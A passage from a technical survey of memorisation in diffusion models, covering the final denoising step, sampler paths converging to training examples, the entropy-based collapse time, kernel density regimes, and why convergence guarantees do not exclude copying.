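This condition would be hard for a network to meet on images, because the squared errors add up over all 3,072 coordinates, and converting an error in the predicted noise into an error in the score multiplies its square by $1/\sigma(t)^2$, which is 50 at $t = 0.01$. But the condition is sufficient, not necessary, so a network that misses it by a wide margin may still copy some of its training data.

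### The final denoising step

Most published samples from diffusion models are not visibly grainy, because many samplers remove the leftover noise with one more step. Earlier work had used similar steps, and *Improved Techniques for Training Score-Based Generative Models* (2020) adopted one for a schedule without shrinkage. Instead of the last sample $x$, the sampler returns $x + \sigma^2 s(x, \sigma)$, which by Tweedie's formula is the network's best guess at the clean image. With shrinkage, the guess also has to be scaled back up:

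$$x_{\text{final}} = e^{\delta}\left(x + \sigma(\delta)^2\, s(x, \delta)\right).$$

The step made no visible difference, but it often improved the Fréchet inception distance (FID), the usual automatic measure of fidelity. *Score-Based Generative Modeling with Critically-Damped Langevin Diffusion* (2021) describes the same effect, which it credits to Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues. Its samplers run to a cut-off of $10^{-3}$ and then take a single denoising step, because imperceptible noise can still worsen the FID considerably. The paper interprets this step as an ordinary step of the stochastic sampler without the fresh noise.

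This interpretation also applies to the two-dimensional experiment above, which Li and colleagues repeated with $\delta = 0$. With the empirical score, a last step of size 0.0005 moves a point almost exactly onto its training example and then adds noise with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2 \times 0.0005} \approx 0.03$. The samples in the $\delta = 0$ plot should therefore still be slightly noisy copies, and they would have been almost exact without that last addition of noise.

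Putting $\hat s$ into the formula for the final step cancels everything except the ideal denoiser, so $x_{\text{final}} = \hat D(x, \delta)$, a weighted mean of training examples. At a small cut-off, one example has practically all the weight. For the earlier pair of images, which differ by 0.5 in every coordinate, a noisy copy of one at $\delta = 0.01$ gives the other a weight of about $e^{-19{,}000}$, give or take a factor of $e^{200}$. Two training images would have to differ by less than about one grey level per channel to share the weight. The final step therefore turns a noisy copy into a clean one, and the cut-off does not prevent copying. A much larger cut-off spreads the weight over several examples, and *Resolving memorization in empirical diffusion model for manifold data in high-dimensional spaces* (Lyu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula at such a cut-off to generate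 new samples.

The denoising step also affects the measurement of copying. At $\delta = 0.01$ a noisy copy of a small colour image lies about 7.8 from its source, because the noise adds up over 3,072 coordinates. The one-third rule counts a sample as memorised if its nearest training example is less than a third as far away as the second-nearest. The noisy copy therefore counts only if every other training image is more than about 22 from the source, a typical difference of 51 grey levels per channel. Noisy copies of images with closer neighbours are classified as new. After the denoising step, the distance to the source is practically zero and all the copies count as memorised.

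### Where a single path ends

The argument so far is about the distribution of many outputs. Baptista and colleagues instead study single paths of the deterministic sampler, run with the empirical score, to find where a given starting noise leads.

Their analysis divides space into a Voronoi diagram, in which the cell of each training example $y_i$ contains every point closer to $y_i$ than to any other training example. The boundaries between cells consist of points where two or more examples tie for nearest. The theorem states that every path of the sampler stays bounded and that, as $t$ goes to zero, it can accumulate only at training examples or on boundaries between cells. If it accumulates anywhere inside a cell, it converges to that cell's training example, and its distance from the example shrinks at least as fast as a constant times $\sigma(t)$.

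The proof is easiest to follow without shrinkage and with a new clock, $v = -\ln \sigma(t)$, which advances by 0.69 each time the noise scale halves. On this clock the sampler obeys

$$\frac{dx}{dv} = \hat D(x,t) - x.$$

In the time variable $-\log\sigma(t)$, the point always moves towards the ideal denoiser's current output at a speed equal to its distance from that output. This variable goes to infinity as $\sigma(t)$ falls to zero, so the point has unlimited time to arrive.

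The denoiser's output is a weighted mean of training examples, so it can never be further from the origin than the longest of them. This keeps the path bounded. Next, suppose that the squared distance from $x$ to its nearest example is smaller than the squared distance to any other example by at least $m^2$. The weight on the nearest example is then at least

$$\frac{1}{1 + (n-1)\,e^{-m^2/2\sigma(t)^2}},$$

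which tends to 1 as the noise fades. With $n = 50{,}000$ and a noise scale of 0.14, a lead of $m^2 = 0.8$ is enough for a weight above 99.99%. Once the noise is low enough, the denoiser's output is so close to the cell's own example that the velocity along the edge of this inner region points inwards, and a path inside the region can't leave. From then on the equation is approximately $dx/dv = y_i - x$. Its solution approaches $y_i$ like $e^{-v}$, which is $\sigma(t)$.

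In this last phase, the deterministic sampler's sample has the form $x = y_i + \sigma(t)\,r$, or $e^{-t}y_i + \sigma(t)\,r$ with shrinkage. The training example $y_i$ and the noise pattern $r$ no longer change, and the noise shrinks with $\sigma(t)$. Stopping at $\delta$ leaves this noise in the sample at scale $\sigma(\delta)$. The stochastic sampler keeps replacing the noise pattern with a fresh one as the noise shrinks, but its output at $\delta$ has the same distribution.

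*Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models* (2026) likens sampling with the exact optimum to nearest-neighbour retrieval from the training data. The comparison fits the end of the process, but the sampler may not return the training example nearest to its starting noise. Baptista and colleagues drew 20 training points from a two-dimensional Gaussian and plotted four paths. The paths first moved towards the bulk of the data, and some then turned sharply when a single example began to dominate. This happens around the collapse time, after which each path leads to one example. All four paths ended at training points, and in a further test with 30 paths, the distances to training points shrank at the predicted rate.

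### Paths that end on a boundary

Some paths end between training examples. Baptista and colleagues place two training points at $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$ and start the sampler on the vertical axis. By symmetry, the two points stay equally far away and keep equal weights, so the path follows the axis to the origin, which is the average of the two points and not a copy of either. A start even slightly off the axis leads to one of the training points. The researchers conjecture that a random Gaussian start has probability zero of ending on a boundary between training examples, and their experiments agree with this.

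The distributional argument seems to prove the conjecture. If the paths start from $\hat p_T$, their distribution at time $t$ is $\hat p_t$, which concentrates on the training examples as $t$ goes to zero. A path that accumulates only on boundaries eventually stays at least some fixed distance from every training example, and the share of paths that far away goes to zero. Such paths therefore have probability zero under $\hat p_T$. They also have probability zero when the starting points are drawn from a standard Gaussian, because both densities are positive everywhere.

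By the same reasoning, when the sampler starts from $\hat p_T$, each training example accounts for exactly $1/n$ of the outputs, and an image that appears five times in the training set accounts for five times as many. Starting from a Gaussian instead changes these shares by no more than the small starting error.

*Elucidating Flow Matching ODE Dynamics with Respect to Data Geometries and Denoisers* (2024) reaches a similar result for flow matching, where paths also enter a slightly shrunken cell around a training point and stay there. For each example, it calculates a noise level below which the cell captures the path. This level is higher for duplicated and isolated examples, which the paper takes as a sign of greater memorisation risk. For duplicates, this fits Somepalli and colleagues' finding that image generators copy repeated training images more often. The exact sampler returns isolated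 examples as often as any others and only commits to them earlier, so any extra risk for them would have to come from how a trained network approximates the optimum.

The flow-matching paper also proves that a model can generalise only if its denoiser generalises near the end of sampling. At low noise, the denoiser has to move a point to the nearest place on the surface where real data lie, but the optimal denoiser for the training set moves it to the nearest training example. The paper therefore suggests that training at the lowest noise levels should not aim for this optimum.

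## When during sampling does an output become tied to one training example?

A path that follows the empirical score ends at one training example, but early in sampling it could still end at many different ones. *Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models* (Biroli, Bonnaire and colleagues, 2024) divides the process into three phases, using data that fall into two classes, such as pictures of pandas and seashores. At first the path is close to pure random motion and can end in either class. At the speciation time its class becomes fixed. It then develops into an image of that class, and the empirical score steers it almost exactly as the true score would. At the collapse time $t_C$ it becomes tied to one training example. Sampling runs from large $t$ down to zero, so a larger $t_C$ means this happens earlier.

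Speciation happens when the noise, whose variance is then close to 1, no longer hides the data's main direction of variation. If the data have variance $\Lambda$ in that direction, the speciation time is $\frac12\log\Lambda$. Collapse depends on the number of training examples.

### When balls of noise stop filling the space

In high dimensions, nearly all noisy versions of $y_i$ lie at about the same distance, $\sigma(t)\sqrt{d}$, from the shrunken example, so one can picture them as a ball of that radius. At small $t$, the $n$ balls are separate and cover almost none of the region where noisy versions of fresh data would lie. The balls grow with $t$ until their combined volume equals that of the region. Biroli and colleagues identify this time with $t_C$. Above $t_C$, the noised training set and the noised data distribution agree to leading order in $d$, while below it the noised training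 set consists of separate lumps.

To turn this into an equation, they measure volume by entropy. In high dimensions, a distribution with density $p_t$ spreads almost evenly over a set of volume $e^{H(t)}$, where $H(t) = -\int p_t \log p_t\,dx$ is its entropy. A single Gaussian ball has entropy $\frac d2\log(2\pi e\,\sigma(t)^2)$, and $n$ separate balls have $\log n$ more. The two volumes are equal when

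$$H(t_C) = \log n + \frac d2 \log\!\left(2\pi e\,\sigma(t_C)^2\right).$$

If we move the last term to the left, that side becomes the mutual information between a clean example and its noisy version, which measures how much the noisy version reveals about its source. Collapse therefore happens when a noisy image carries just enough information to single out its source among $n$ candidates. For 50,000 candidates, this requires $\log n = 10.8$ nats, or 15.6 bits.

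Biroli and colleagues derived their criterion at the level of rigour usual in theoretical physics. In *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models*, Hunt, Kamb and Ganguli (2026) prove the information version for a very broad class of data distributions. The entropy of the weights $w_i(x,t)$ is $\log n$ when all training examples have equal weight and zero when one example has all of it. In the limit of many examples and many dimensions, this entropy equals $\log n$ minus the mutual information until it reaches zero, where it stays. The proof also covers models in which each pixel's output depends only on a patch of the noisy image. A patch carries less information, so the entropy reaches zero later in sampling. Hunt and colleagues computed the weights for $5 \times 5$ pixel patches on CIFAR-10 and CelebA. As predicted, the entropy fell to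 zero as the noise decreased, then stayed there.

### The formula for Gaussian clusters

Suppose the data form Gaussian clusters with variance $s^2$ in every coordinate. Noising turns this variance into $s^2e^{-2t} + \sigma(t)^2$, and the entropy of a cluster is $\frac d2\log\!\left(2\pi e\,(s^2e^{-2t} + \sigma(t)^2)\right)$. A second cluster adds at most $\log 2$, which is negligible next to $d$. The criterion then reads

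$$\log n = \frac d2\log\!\left(1 + \frac{s^2e^{-2t}}{\sigma(t)^2}\right),$$

and solving for $t$ gives

$$t_C = \frac12\log\!\left(1 + \frac{s^2}{n^{2/d}-1}\right).$$

Biroli and colleagues also derive the formula by asking which training examples contribute most to the density at a noisy copy of $y_1$. The term for $y_1$ itself is about $e^{-d/2}$, up to a factor that all terms share. The other $n-1$ terms add up, on average, to about

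$$n\,e^{-d/2}\left(1 + \frac{s^2e^{-2t}}{\sigma(t)^2}\right)^{-d/2}.$$

The term for $y_1$ is larger when $n$ is below $\left(1 + s^2e^{-2t}/\sigma(t)^2\right)^{d/2}$, which is the same condition as before.

The average needs care, because each term is the exponential of a number of order $d$. A few exceptionally close examples can dominate the average even though a typical training set contains none. Physicists know sums of this kind from the random energy model, which Bernard Derrida introduced as a simple model of glass. When such a system cools, it condenses into a handful of its lowest-energy states. Here the squared distance to a training example plays the part of the energy, and falling noise plays the part of cooling. From the known solution of the model, Biroli and colleagues conclude that the average can be trusted for all $t$ above $t_C$. (One appendix to their paper has the inequality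 the wrong way round. The main text has it right.)

The argument carries over to other kinds of diffusion. *Dynamical Regimes of Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026) applies it to models that corrupt symbols instead of adding Gaussian noise, and finds that the entropy criterion and the random energy model again give the same collapse time. *Dynamical Regimes of Multimodal Diffusion Models* (Albrychiewicz, Franco Valiente and Chen, 2026) studies models that generate two linked outputs, such as sound and video. In its calculations, a stronger link between the two changes the speciation time considerably but the collapse time very little.

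### Fifty thousand small images

For a training set the size of CIFAR-10, $n$ is 50,000 and $d$ is 3,072. With $s^2 = 1$, the formula gives a collapse time of 2.48. At that time, the clean image is scaled by 0.08 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.996, twelve times as large. The sampling path becomes tied to one training example while the image still looks like static.

The volume argument explains why an output becomes tied to one training example so early in sampling. At $t = 2.48$, each ball of noise has a radius of 55.2, and the region of noised data has a radius of 55.4. The radii differ by only 0.35%, but volume grows as the 3,072nd power of the radius, so it takes 50,000 balls to fill the region.

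Adding data hardly helps, because lowering $t_C$ to a typical cut-off of 0.01 would take about $10^{2616}$ training images. With any realistic number, a sampler that stops at 0.01 runs well past the collapse time, so the noisy copies it returns are expected.

The formula assumes that the sampler follows the empirical score exactly and that all coordinates vary independently with the same variance. In photographs, neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, so a noisy pixel adds little information to that of its neighbours. The formula also assumes Gaussian data, and a Gaussian has the highest entropy of any distribution with a given covariance, a fact that Hunt and colleagues use to bound the information in real images from above. For both reasons, the formula gives the earliest possible collapse for a given pixel variance, and real data collapse later. Pixels between $-1$ and 1 typically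 have a variance of about 0.25 instead of 1, which lowers the predicted collapse time from 2.48 to 1.80.

George, Veiga and Macris (2025), in *Analysis of Diffusion Models for Manifold Data*, work out the collapse time for data that lie on a surface of only $p$ dimensions. If the surface is flat and the data have unit variance in each of its $p$ directions, the exponent $2/d$ in the formula becomes $2/p$. The number of examples needed to keep the collapse late then grows exponentially with $p$ and no longer with $d$. This makes a vast difference to the numbers, but part of it comes from the choice of variance:

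| Data in 3,072 dimensions | $t_C$ with 50,000 examples | Examples needed for $t_C = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|
| Varying in all directions, variance 1 in each | 2.48 | about $10^{2616}$ |
| Varying in 30 directions, variance 1 in each | 0.33 | about $4 \times 10^{25}$ |
| Varying in 30 directions, same total variance as in the first row | 2.29 | about $4 \times 10^{55}$ |

The images in the second row have a hundredth of the contrast energy of those in the first. George and colleagues also analyse a randomly tilted plane that keeps the variance of each pixel near 1, as in the third row. They call the difference between their two versions negligible when $p$ is much smaller than $d$, but they assume that $n$ is exponential in $d$. With 50,000 examples the difference is large, because the information in a noisy image depends mainly on the total variance as long as the noise is at least as strong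 as the data in each direction. Low dimension alone does little to delay the collapse at realistic sample sizes. It reduces the number of examples needed for a late collapse, but $4 \times 10^{25}$ is still too many to collect.

When directions differ in variance, a model may lose them at different times. *Losing dimensions* (2024) finds that as data become scarce, a diffusion model gradually loses its ability to vary along independent directions before it copies exactly. *A Geometric Framework for Understanding Memorization in Generative Models* (2024) proposes a related definition, in which a model memorises at a point when the surface it has learned there has too few dimensions. An exact copy is then the extreme case, in which the surface has shrunk to a single point.

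### Tests on trained networks

Biroli and colleagues first checked the formula on simulated Gaussian clusters with 20,000 training points and several values of $d$. They estimated the entropy from 250,000 noisy draws, and the collapse times agreed well with the prediction.

They then trained networks on photographs. Two training sets contained 2,000 ImageNet pictures of lesser pandas and seashores, at 16 and 32 pixels square. A third contained 200 pictures of churches and conference rooms from LSUN, a collection of scenes, at 64 pixels square. The network was a U-Net with 25.7 million parameters, trained for 350,000 steps. They kept the training sets small because with more data the network could not represent the sharp changes of the empirical score at small $t$.

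Two experiments measured the collapse time, when a sampling path commits to one training example. The first ran the stochastic sampler down to some time $t$, cloned the path and let the two clones continue with independent noise. If the path has already committed to a training example, both clones should end at it. The share of pairs that did so rose from near zero at large $t$ to one at small $t$. The second experiment followed a single path, recorded the last time its nearest training example changed, and averaged this time over thousands of paths. When paths were cloned at this average time, about 60% of pairs ended at the same example on all three datasets, so the two measurements agree.

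The entropy criterion was also first met close to the average measured time. Biroli and colleagues did not know the entropy of all noised photographs, so they used that of the noised training set, which is almost the same until collapse.

Individual paths collapse at different times, as expected in finite dimensions. For the Gaussian example with 50,000 points, the information that a noisy image carries about its source averages 10.8 at the collapse time and varies by about 4.6 between draws. This spreads individual collapse times over roughly 0.2 on either side of 2.48.

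These experiments confirm the theory for networks that copy. With 40,000 LSUN pictures instead of 200, the same network produced new images, which the collapse time cannot explain. For unit-variance data in the 12,288 dimensions of these pictures, the formula gives a collapse time of 3.53 for 200 examples and 3.18 for 40,000, so the output of a sampler with the exact empirical score would become tied to one training example very early in both cases. The network trained on more pictures must have learned a function other than that score.

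### The same transition in kernel density estimates

The empirical score is the score of a kernel density estimate, and such estimates also have a transition. In *Kernel Density Estimators in Large Dimensions*, Biroli and Mézard (2024) study how the estimate at a fresh point $x$ varies between training sets. They find three regimes when $n$ and $d$ grow together with $(\log n)/d$ constant, whereas classical theory lets $n$ grow with $d$ fixed.

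With a large bandwidth, many examples contribute to the estimate, and its fluctuations around its average are Gaussian. Below a first bandwidth threshold, the estimate still stays near its average, but large deviations become much more common. Below a second, lower threshold, a few of the nearest examples account for almost all of the estimate. The average over training sets is then misleading, because rare sets that contain an example very close to $x$ inflate it.

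For Gaussian data with unit variance and $(\log n)/d = 0.1$, the thresholds are at bandwidths of 1.61 and 1.37. Biroli and Mézard illustrated the regimes by drawing 100,000 training sets of 164 points in 51 dimensions. At a bandwidth of 3, the distribution of the logarithm of the estimate peaked at the value corresponding to the average. At 0.9, it peaked elsewhere, and the estimate itself had a heavy tail.

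For the same data, the sampler collapses earlier, at a noise scale of about 2.1 relative to the unshrunken data. This happens because it evaluates the estimate at noisy points, which lie further out, where training examples are sparser.

The best bandwidth also falls below the second threshold. Biroli and Mézard measure the quality of an estimate by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and estimated distributions. They show that, for Gaussian data, the optimal bandwidth is about the distance from a new point to its nearest training example, divided by $\sqrt d$. In the example above, that is about 1.04. So even the best estimate depends on only a few neighbours at any point, and a sample from it is a training example plus noise as strong as the data.

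### Which examples a model copies first

One model often generates some new samples and copies others from its training data, whereas the theories so far describe a typical data point and predict that the whole model switches from generating to copying. *Local Coverage Governs Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Merger and Goldt, 2026) explains this mixture with a version of the theory that applies to each region of the data separately.

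They start from a kernel density estimate and replace each Gaussian bump with a uniform ball, which makes the calculation easier. Let $p_{\text{in}}(x)$ be the probability that a fresh example falls within one ball's radius of the point $x$. Among $n$ training examples, an average of $n\,p_{\text{in}}(x)$ do so. In the limit where $d$ and $\log n$ grow together, Merger and Goldt prove that the estimate at $x$ vanishes if

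$$\frac1d\log p_{\text{in}}(x) < -\frac{\log n}{d},$$

which means that the expected number of neighbours is far below one. The probability of finding no neighbour at all is $(1 - p_{\text{in}}(x))^n$, and this tends to one under the condition. In such regions the estimate consists of isolated peaks at training examples, so a model that follows it can only copy. Where the inequality points the other way, many examples lie within reach of $x$ and the estimate approaches a local average of the true density.

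The balls around training examples shrink during sampling, so those around isolated examples stop overlapping with others first and start to capture sampling paths while the noise is still strong. As the previous section showed, a sampler with the exact empirical score still returns every example equally often. But a network that follows the empirical score only at high noise would copy mainly the isolated examples.

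Merger and Goldt tested this prediction by training U-Nets for a million steps on CIFAR-10 subsets of increasing size, starting from 1,000 images. They generated 4,000 samples from each network. They measured the sparsity of each training image, defined as the average squared distance to its ten nearest neighbours in the training set. They then assigned each generated sample to its nearest training image and computed how much closer that image was than the second-nearest.

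The model trained on 1,000 images mostly produced copies of its training images. Models trained on larger subsets produced both copies and new images, and images in sparse regions accounted for a larger share of the copies. As the training set grew, copying declined and depended less on sparsity. The results were similar on CelebA portraits reduced to 32×32 pixels in greyscale, and they held for several definitions of a copy.

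Part of this trend may come from how they measured copying, because comparing with the second-nearest image favours isolated sources, as it did for the noisy copies in the previous section. Merger and Goldt ran the same calculation on held-out photographs instead of generated samples and found almost no dependence on sparsity. This control rules out an effect of the data's geometry on images that are not copies, but it does not remove the bias among near-copies.

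Sparsity also differs between kinds of picture. In CIFAR-10, aeroplanes and ships resemble one another more than cars and trucks do, probably because many have a plain blue background, and the networks copied the cars and trucks more. In CelebA, they copied portraits with hats more than portraits without. Portraits with hats have fewer neighbours both because they vary more and because they make up only about 5% of the dataset, and the experiment does not separate these two effects. When Merger and Goldt trained on equal numbers of CIFAR-10 images and handwritten digits, the networks copied the digits less, as expected given that digits are more alike.

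The theory predicts a sharp boundary between copying and generating new images, but copying increased gradually with sparsity in all the experiments. Merger and Goldt suspect that the finite dimension of the images blurs the boundary, and they did not estimate where it lies for any of their datasets. They also measured distances between images in pixel space, but a network may use a different measure of similarity. If it treats a shifted copy of an object as nearly the same picture, for instance, an image that looks isolated in pixel space may have many neighbours under the network's measure.

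## Can a model with an accurate score still produce copies?

Theorists have proved that a diffusion model with an accurate score draws its samples from nearly the right distribution. Li and colleagues argue that these proofs do not rule out copying, because with enough training examples the empirical score is as accurate as the proofs require, yet a sampler that uses it still returns noisy copies. Their mathematics is largely correct, but at the sample sizes it requires, nobody could distinguish these copies from fresh data. At realistic sample sizes, the empirical score is not accurate.

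### The convergence guarantees

Benton, De Bortoli and colleagues (2023), in *Nearly d-Linear Convergence Bounds for Diffusion Models via Stochastic Localization*, proved the guarantee that Li and colleagues use. Let $q$ be the output distribution of the stochastic sampler when it uses some score estimate $s$ and stops at the cut-off $\delta$. The data need only have finite variance. If the squared error of $s$, averaged over noised data and added up over time, is at most $\varepsilon^2$, then

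$$\mathrm{KL}(p_\delta\,\|\,q) \;\lesssim\; \varepsilon^2 + d\,e^{-2T} + \text{solver error},$$

where $\lesssim$ hides a universal constant and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The solver error falls to the order of $\varepsilon^2$ after a number of steps that grows in proportion to $d$, up to logarithms. Earlier bounds either grew with $d^2$ or required a smooth score.

The total variation distance is at most the square root of half the divergence. Li and colleagues leave out the solver error and state the result as their Theorem 2.3:

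$$\mathrm{TV}(q, p_\delta) \;\lesssim\; \varepsilon + \sqrt d\,e^{-T}.$$

(They average the squared error over time instead of adding it up, which should put a factor of about $\sqrt T$ in front of $\varepsilon$. For small colour images and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the factor is 2.5 and does not affect the argument.)

The proof uses Girsanov's theorem, as did the earlier bound for samplers that nearly follow the empirical score, but here the error is measured against the true score, on noised fresh data. The theorem assumes that the score is accurate, and Benton and colleagues warn that this assumption "may not capture the full practical difficulty of learning the score".

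### An empirical score that meets the condition

Theorem 3.1 of Li and colleagues shows that the empirical score can satisfy this assumption. The true score is a ratio of two averages over the data distribution, and the empirical score is the same ratio with averages over the training set. The squared error of each average shrinks like $1/n$. For Gaussian data and a fixed cut-off, the theorem puts the mean squared score error below $\varepsilon^2$ with probability at least $1-\eta$ if

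$$n \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\eta\,\varepsilon^2}\cdot\frac{O(d)}{(2\delta)^{(d+4)/2}}.$$

For data of any shape that lies inside a ball of radius about $\sqrt d$, the last factor becomes $\exp(O(d)/\delta)$. Li and colleagues also measured the error on two-dimensional Gaussian data and found that it fell roughly in proportion to $1/n$.

Together, the theorems imply that the sampler's output is close to the noised data distribution when $n$ is large enough. By Li and colleagues' Theorem 4.3, it is also close to a kernel density estimate. They say this does not contradict the convergence guarantees, since one distribution can be close to both. They object that closeness between distributions measures only what they call imitation. A generative model also needs what they call creativity, the ability to produce samples that are independent of the training set, and a kernel density estimate never does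 this, however accurate it is.

### Can anyone tell these copies from fresh data?

A natural test for a copy is whether an output lies within some distance $r$ of a training example. Total variation distance is the largest difference in probability over all events, and passing this test is an event. Both theorems apply to the particular training set, so the event may depend on it. If the total variation distance is at most $\varepsilon$, the probabilities that the sampler's outputs and noised fresh data pass the test differ by at most $\varepsilon$, whatever the value of $r$. The same limit applies to a person trying to tell the two apart from one output, even with the whole training set and unlimited time. This bound follows directly from the definition, but Li and colleagues do not state it.

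A small example shows what happens to the copies. Take two-dimensional Gaussian data with unit variance and a cut-off of 0.01. For Gaussian data with unit variance, one can compute the expected chi-squared distance between the noised training set and the noised data distribution exactly, and this gives

$$\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{TV}(\hat p_\delta, p_\delta) \;\le\; \frac12\sqrt{\frac{\sigma(\delta)^{-2d}-1}{n}}.$$

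With $d = 2$, about 64,000 examples reduce this bound to 0.1. Each output lies about 0.18 from its source, but the nearest training example is only about 0.01 away. On average, several hundred examples are closer than the source, so nobody could identify the source from the output. A fresh point from the same distribution has just as many training examples around it.

Li and colleagues' two-dimensional experiment produced visible clusters because it had only 100 training points. A test with $r = 0.42$, three times the remaining noise, would flag 99% of the experiment's samples but only about a third of fresh points with noise added. The total variation distance is therefore at least 0.65, and the empirical score is too inaccurate for the guarantee to be informative. By the same bound as before, about six million training points would be enough to bring the distance down to 0.1, and the clusters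 would merge into a single cloud.

### Published definitions of copying

Comparing outputs with fresh data is an established way to define copying. *A Non-Parametric Test to Detect Data-Copying in Generative Models* (Meehan, Chaudhuri and Dasgupta, 2020) compares a generated sample with a fresh example to see which is closer to its nearest training example. For a perfect generator, each is closer half the time. A model copies if its samples are systematically closer, either overall or within some region of the data. If the model's distribution is within total variation distance $\varepsilon$ of the data distribution, the generated sample is closer in at most $\tfrac12 + \varepsilon$ of comparisons overall. The paper also proves that when a Gaussian kernel density estimate uses the bandwidth that gives fresh data the highest likelihood, a weighted average of squared distances to the training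 set is equal for generated samples and fresh data.

Bhattacharjee, Dasgupta and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Data-Copying in Generative Models*, give a more local definition of copying. A sample is a copy of a training example if both lie in a ball centred on that example to which the model gives at least $\lambda$ times as much probability as the true distribution does, with $\lambda$ above 1. The ball's true probability must also be below a chosen limit. They treat copying as a property of the output density, "not of the training algorithm used". They show that for any number of examples $n$ and any choice of bandwidths, there is a distribution for which a kernel density estimate copies in at least a tenth of its samples, with probability at least a third. For a well-behaved distribution and suitable bandwidths, the copying disappears as $n$ grows. By this definition, the sampler of Li and colleagues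 stops copying in the regime where Theorem 3.1 makes its score accurate.

Li and colleagues call for new criteria and point to two proposals. In one, Yi and colleagues measure generalisation by the mutual information between the generated data and the training set, where less information means better generalisation. For a single output, this criterion agrees with the test above, although it seems to capture dependence on the training set directly. The distribution of noisy copies, averaged over all possible training sets, is exactly $p_\delta$, so the mutual information equals the expected Kullback–Leibler divergence from $\hat p_\delta$ to $p_\delta$. This is at most 0.04 nats in the example with 64,000 points and about 6,000 nats with 50,000 Gaussian examples in 3,072 dimensions.

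The other proposal is to require a generator to stay away from the training set. *Statistically Optimal Generative Modeling with Maximum Deviation from the Empirical Distribution* (2023) proves that a generator stays away if a smooth function can recover its random input from its output. But any fixed minimum distance would also rule out a perfect generator once the training examples are dense enough, as in the two-dimensional example.

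### How many examples would it take?

At a cut-off of $\delta = 0.01$, the factor $(2\delta)^{-(d+4)/2}$ in Theorem 3.1 is about $10^5$ in two dimensions, $8 \times 10^{11}$ in ten, and $10^{2613}$ for a small colour image with $d = 3{,}072$. The factor goes to infinity as $\delta$ goes to zero, so the theorem does not cover a sampler that runs to the end and returns exact training examples.

The proof does not quite support the exponent in the theorem. For Gaussian data it treats a factor of $\sigma(t)^{-d}$ as a constant, and restoring this factor roughly doubles the exponent. The printed figure is still close to the number of examples required for such data, because the volume argument for the collapse time gave $10^{2616}$ for the same dimension and cut-off.

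Theorem 3.1 gives only a sufficient number of examples. Goldfeld, Greenewald and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence of Smoothed Empirical Measures with Applications to Entropy Estimation*, provide evidence that the exponential growth with dimension is unavoidable in general. They compare the noised training set with the noised distribution without using scores. For data without heavy tails, the expected total variation distance between the two is at most $c^d/\sqrt n$, where $c$ depends on the noise level. They also prove that any method for estimating the entropy of noised data needs a number of examples exponential in the dimension in the worst case. One such method takes the entropy of the noised training set, and its error is small whenever a weighted form of the total variation distance is small. The noised training set therefore can't be close, in this weighted sense, to every noised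 distribution unless it has exponentially many examples.

Photographs are not the worst case and may vary in far fewer directions than they have pixels. But even for data that vary in only 30 directions, the collapse-time formula gave at least $4 \times 10^{25}$ examples. A photograph collection large enough for Theorem 3.1 to apply at a small cut-off would contain a near-duplicate of almost every photograph anyone could take.

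With 50,000 Gaussian examples in 3,072 dimensions, copies are easy to detect. At $\delta = 0.01$, an output lies about 7.8 from its source, while a noised fresh example lies about 75 from the nearest training example. The empirical score is inaccurate at low noise. On noised fresh data at $t = 0.01$, its mean squared error is about 14 million, while a function that returned zero everywhere would have an error of 3,072, the mean squared length of the true score. The convergence guarantee does not apply to a model with this much error, so such a model is not a counterexample.

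Later papers describe the result of Li and colleagues in ways that seem to conflict. Baptista and colleagues cite it as an example of a score that has a small estimation error but yields only blurred training data. Dupuis, Shariatian and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithm- and Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds for Diffusion Models*, cite it as showing that a model that memorises a finite training set has a considerable score error relative to the true distribution. The first description applies when $n$ is astronomically large, and the second applies to training sets of realistic size.

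### What a small distance still allows

A small total variation distance rules out some kinds of copying that other measures miss. Bhattacharjee and colleagues construct a model that returns training points 40% of the time and poor, spread-out samples otherwise. The overall version of Meehan and colleagues' test misses the copying because the poor samples are unusually far from the training set, which cancels out the copies. This model's total variation distance from the true distribution is at least 0.4, since fresh data almost never coincide with a training point. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also acknowledge that their own definition would miss a model that put a colour filter on its training images, because the results lie far from the originals in pixel space. A small total variation distance limits this kind of copying to a small share of outputs, because it bounds the difference in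 probability for every event, including the event that removing the filter gives a training image.

A model that produces fresh data 95% of the time and training examples 5% of the time has a total variation distance of at most 0.05 from the truth. Theorists would consider that a good result, but one output in twenty would be a copy. In the terms of Bhattacharjee and colleagues, if the balls around the copied examples do not overlap, a distance of $\varepsilon$ limits the share of copies to $\varepsilon\lambda/(\lambda-1)$, which is $2\varepsilon$ for $\lambda = 2$. A guarantee would need an $\varepsilon$ of about $10^{-6}$ to rule out copying at a rate of one in a million.

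The guarantee also covers only one output at a time. For $k$ independent outputs, the total variation distance can be up to $k$ times as large, so a distance of 0.1 is a weak guarantee for a batch of ten or more. This supports Li and colleagues' view that a kernel density estimate holds only a finite amount of information. With enough samples from the two-dimensional example, the small bumps in the density around training points would become visible, even though no single sample reveals its source.

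A model that produces no copies can still be inaccurate. Maillard and Goldt (2026), in *Memorisation, convergence and generalisation in generative models*, study a linear model that estimates the covariance of Gaussian data from $n$ examples and generates new samples with that covariance. They measure memorisation by the cosine similarity between a sample and the most similar training example. In high dimensions this similarity falls roughly like $\sqrt{2\log n/n}$, to about 0.3 at 100 examples. The learned distribution approaches the true one only when $n$ is comparable to the dimension $d$. For data with thousands of dimensions, a model trained on a few hundred examples therefore avoids copying but still generates from the wrong distribution.

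The choice of distance also matters. In Maillard and Goldt's data, one direction has a larger variance than the others. To leading order, the Kullback–Leibler divergence divided by $d$ is the same whether or not the model has found that direction, because it is only one among $d$. Total variation distance does depend on whether the model has found it, as does a measure based on the largest discrepancy along any single direction. If the variance in that direction is 5 and the model gives it a variance of 1, the total variation distance is at least 0.37.

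For practical models, the main gap in the convergence guarantees is that they assume an accurate score. Marion and Wu consider the way errors spread through the sampler well understood and want theorists to turn to what the network learns. Dupuis and colleagues take a step in this direction by splitting the score error into three parts:

$$\text{score error} = \underbrace{\text{distance from } \hat s}_{\text{on noised training data}} + \underbrace{\text{fresh loss} - \text{training loss}}_{\text{of the network}} + \underbrace{\text{minimum of } L_n - \text{minimum of } L}_{\text{same for every network}}$$

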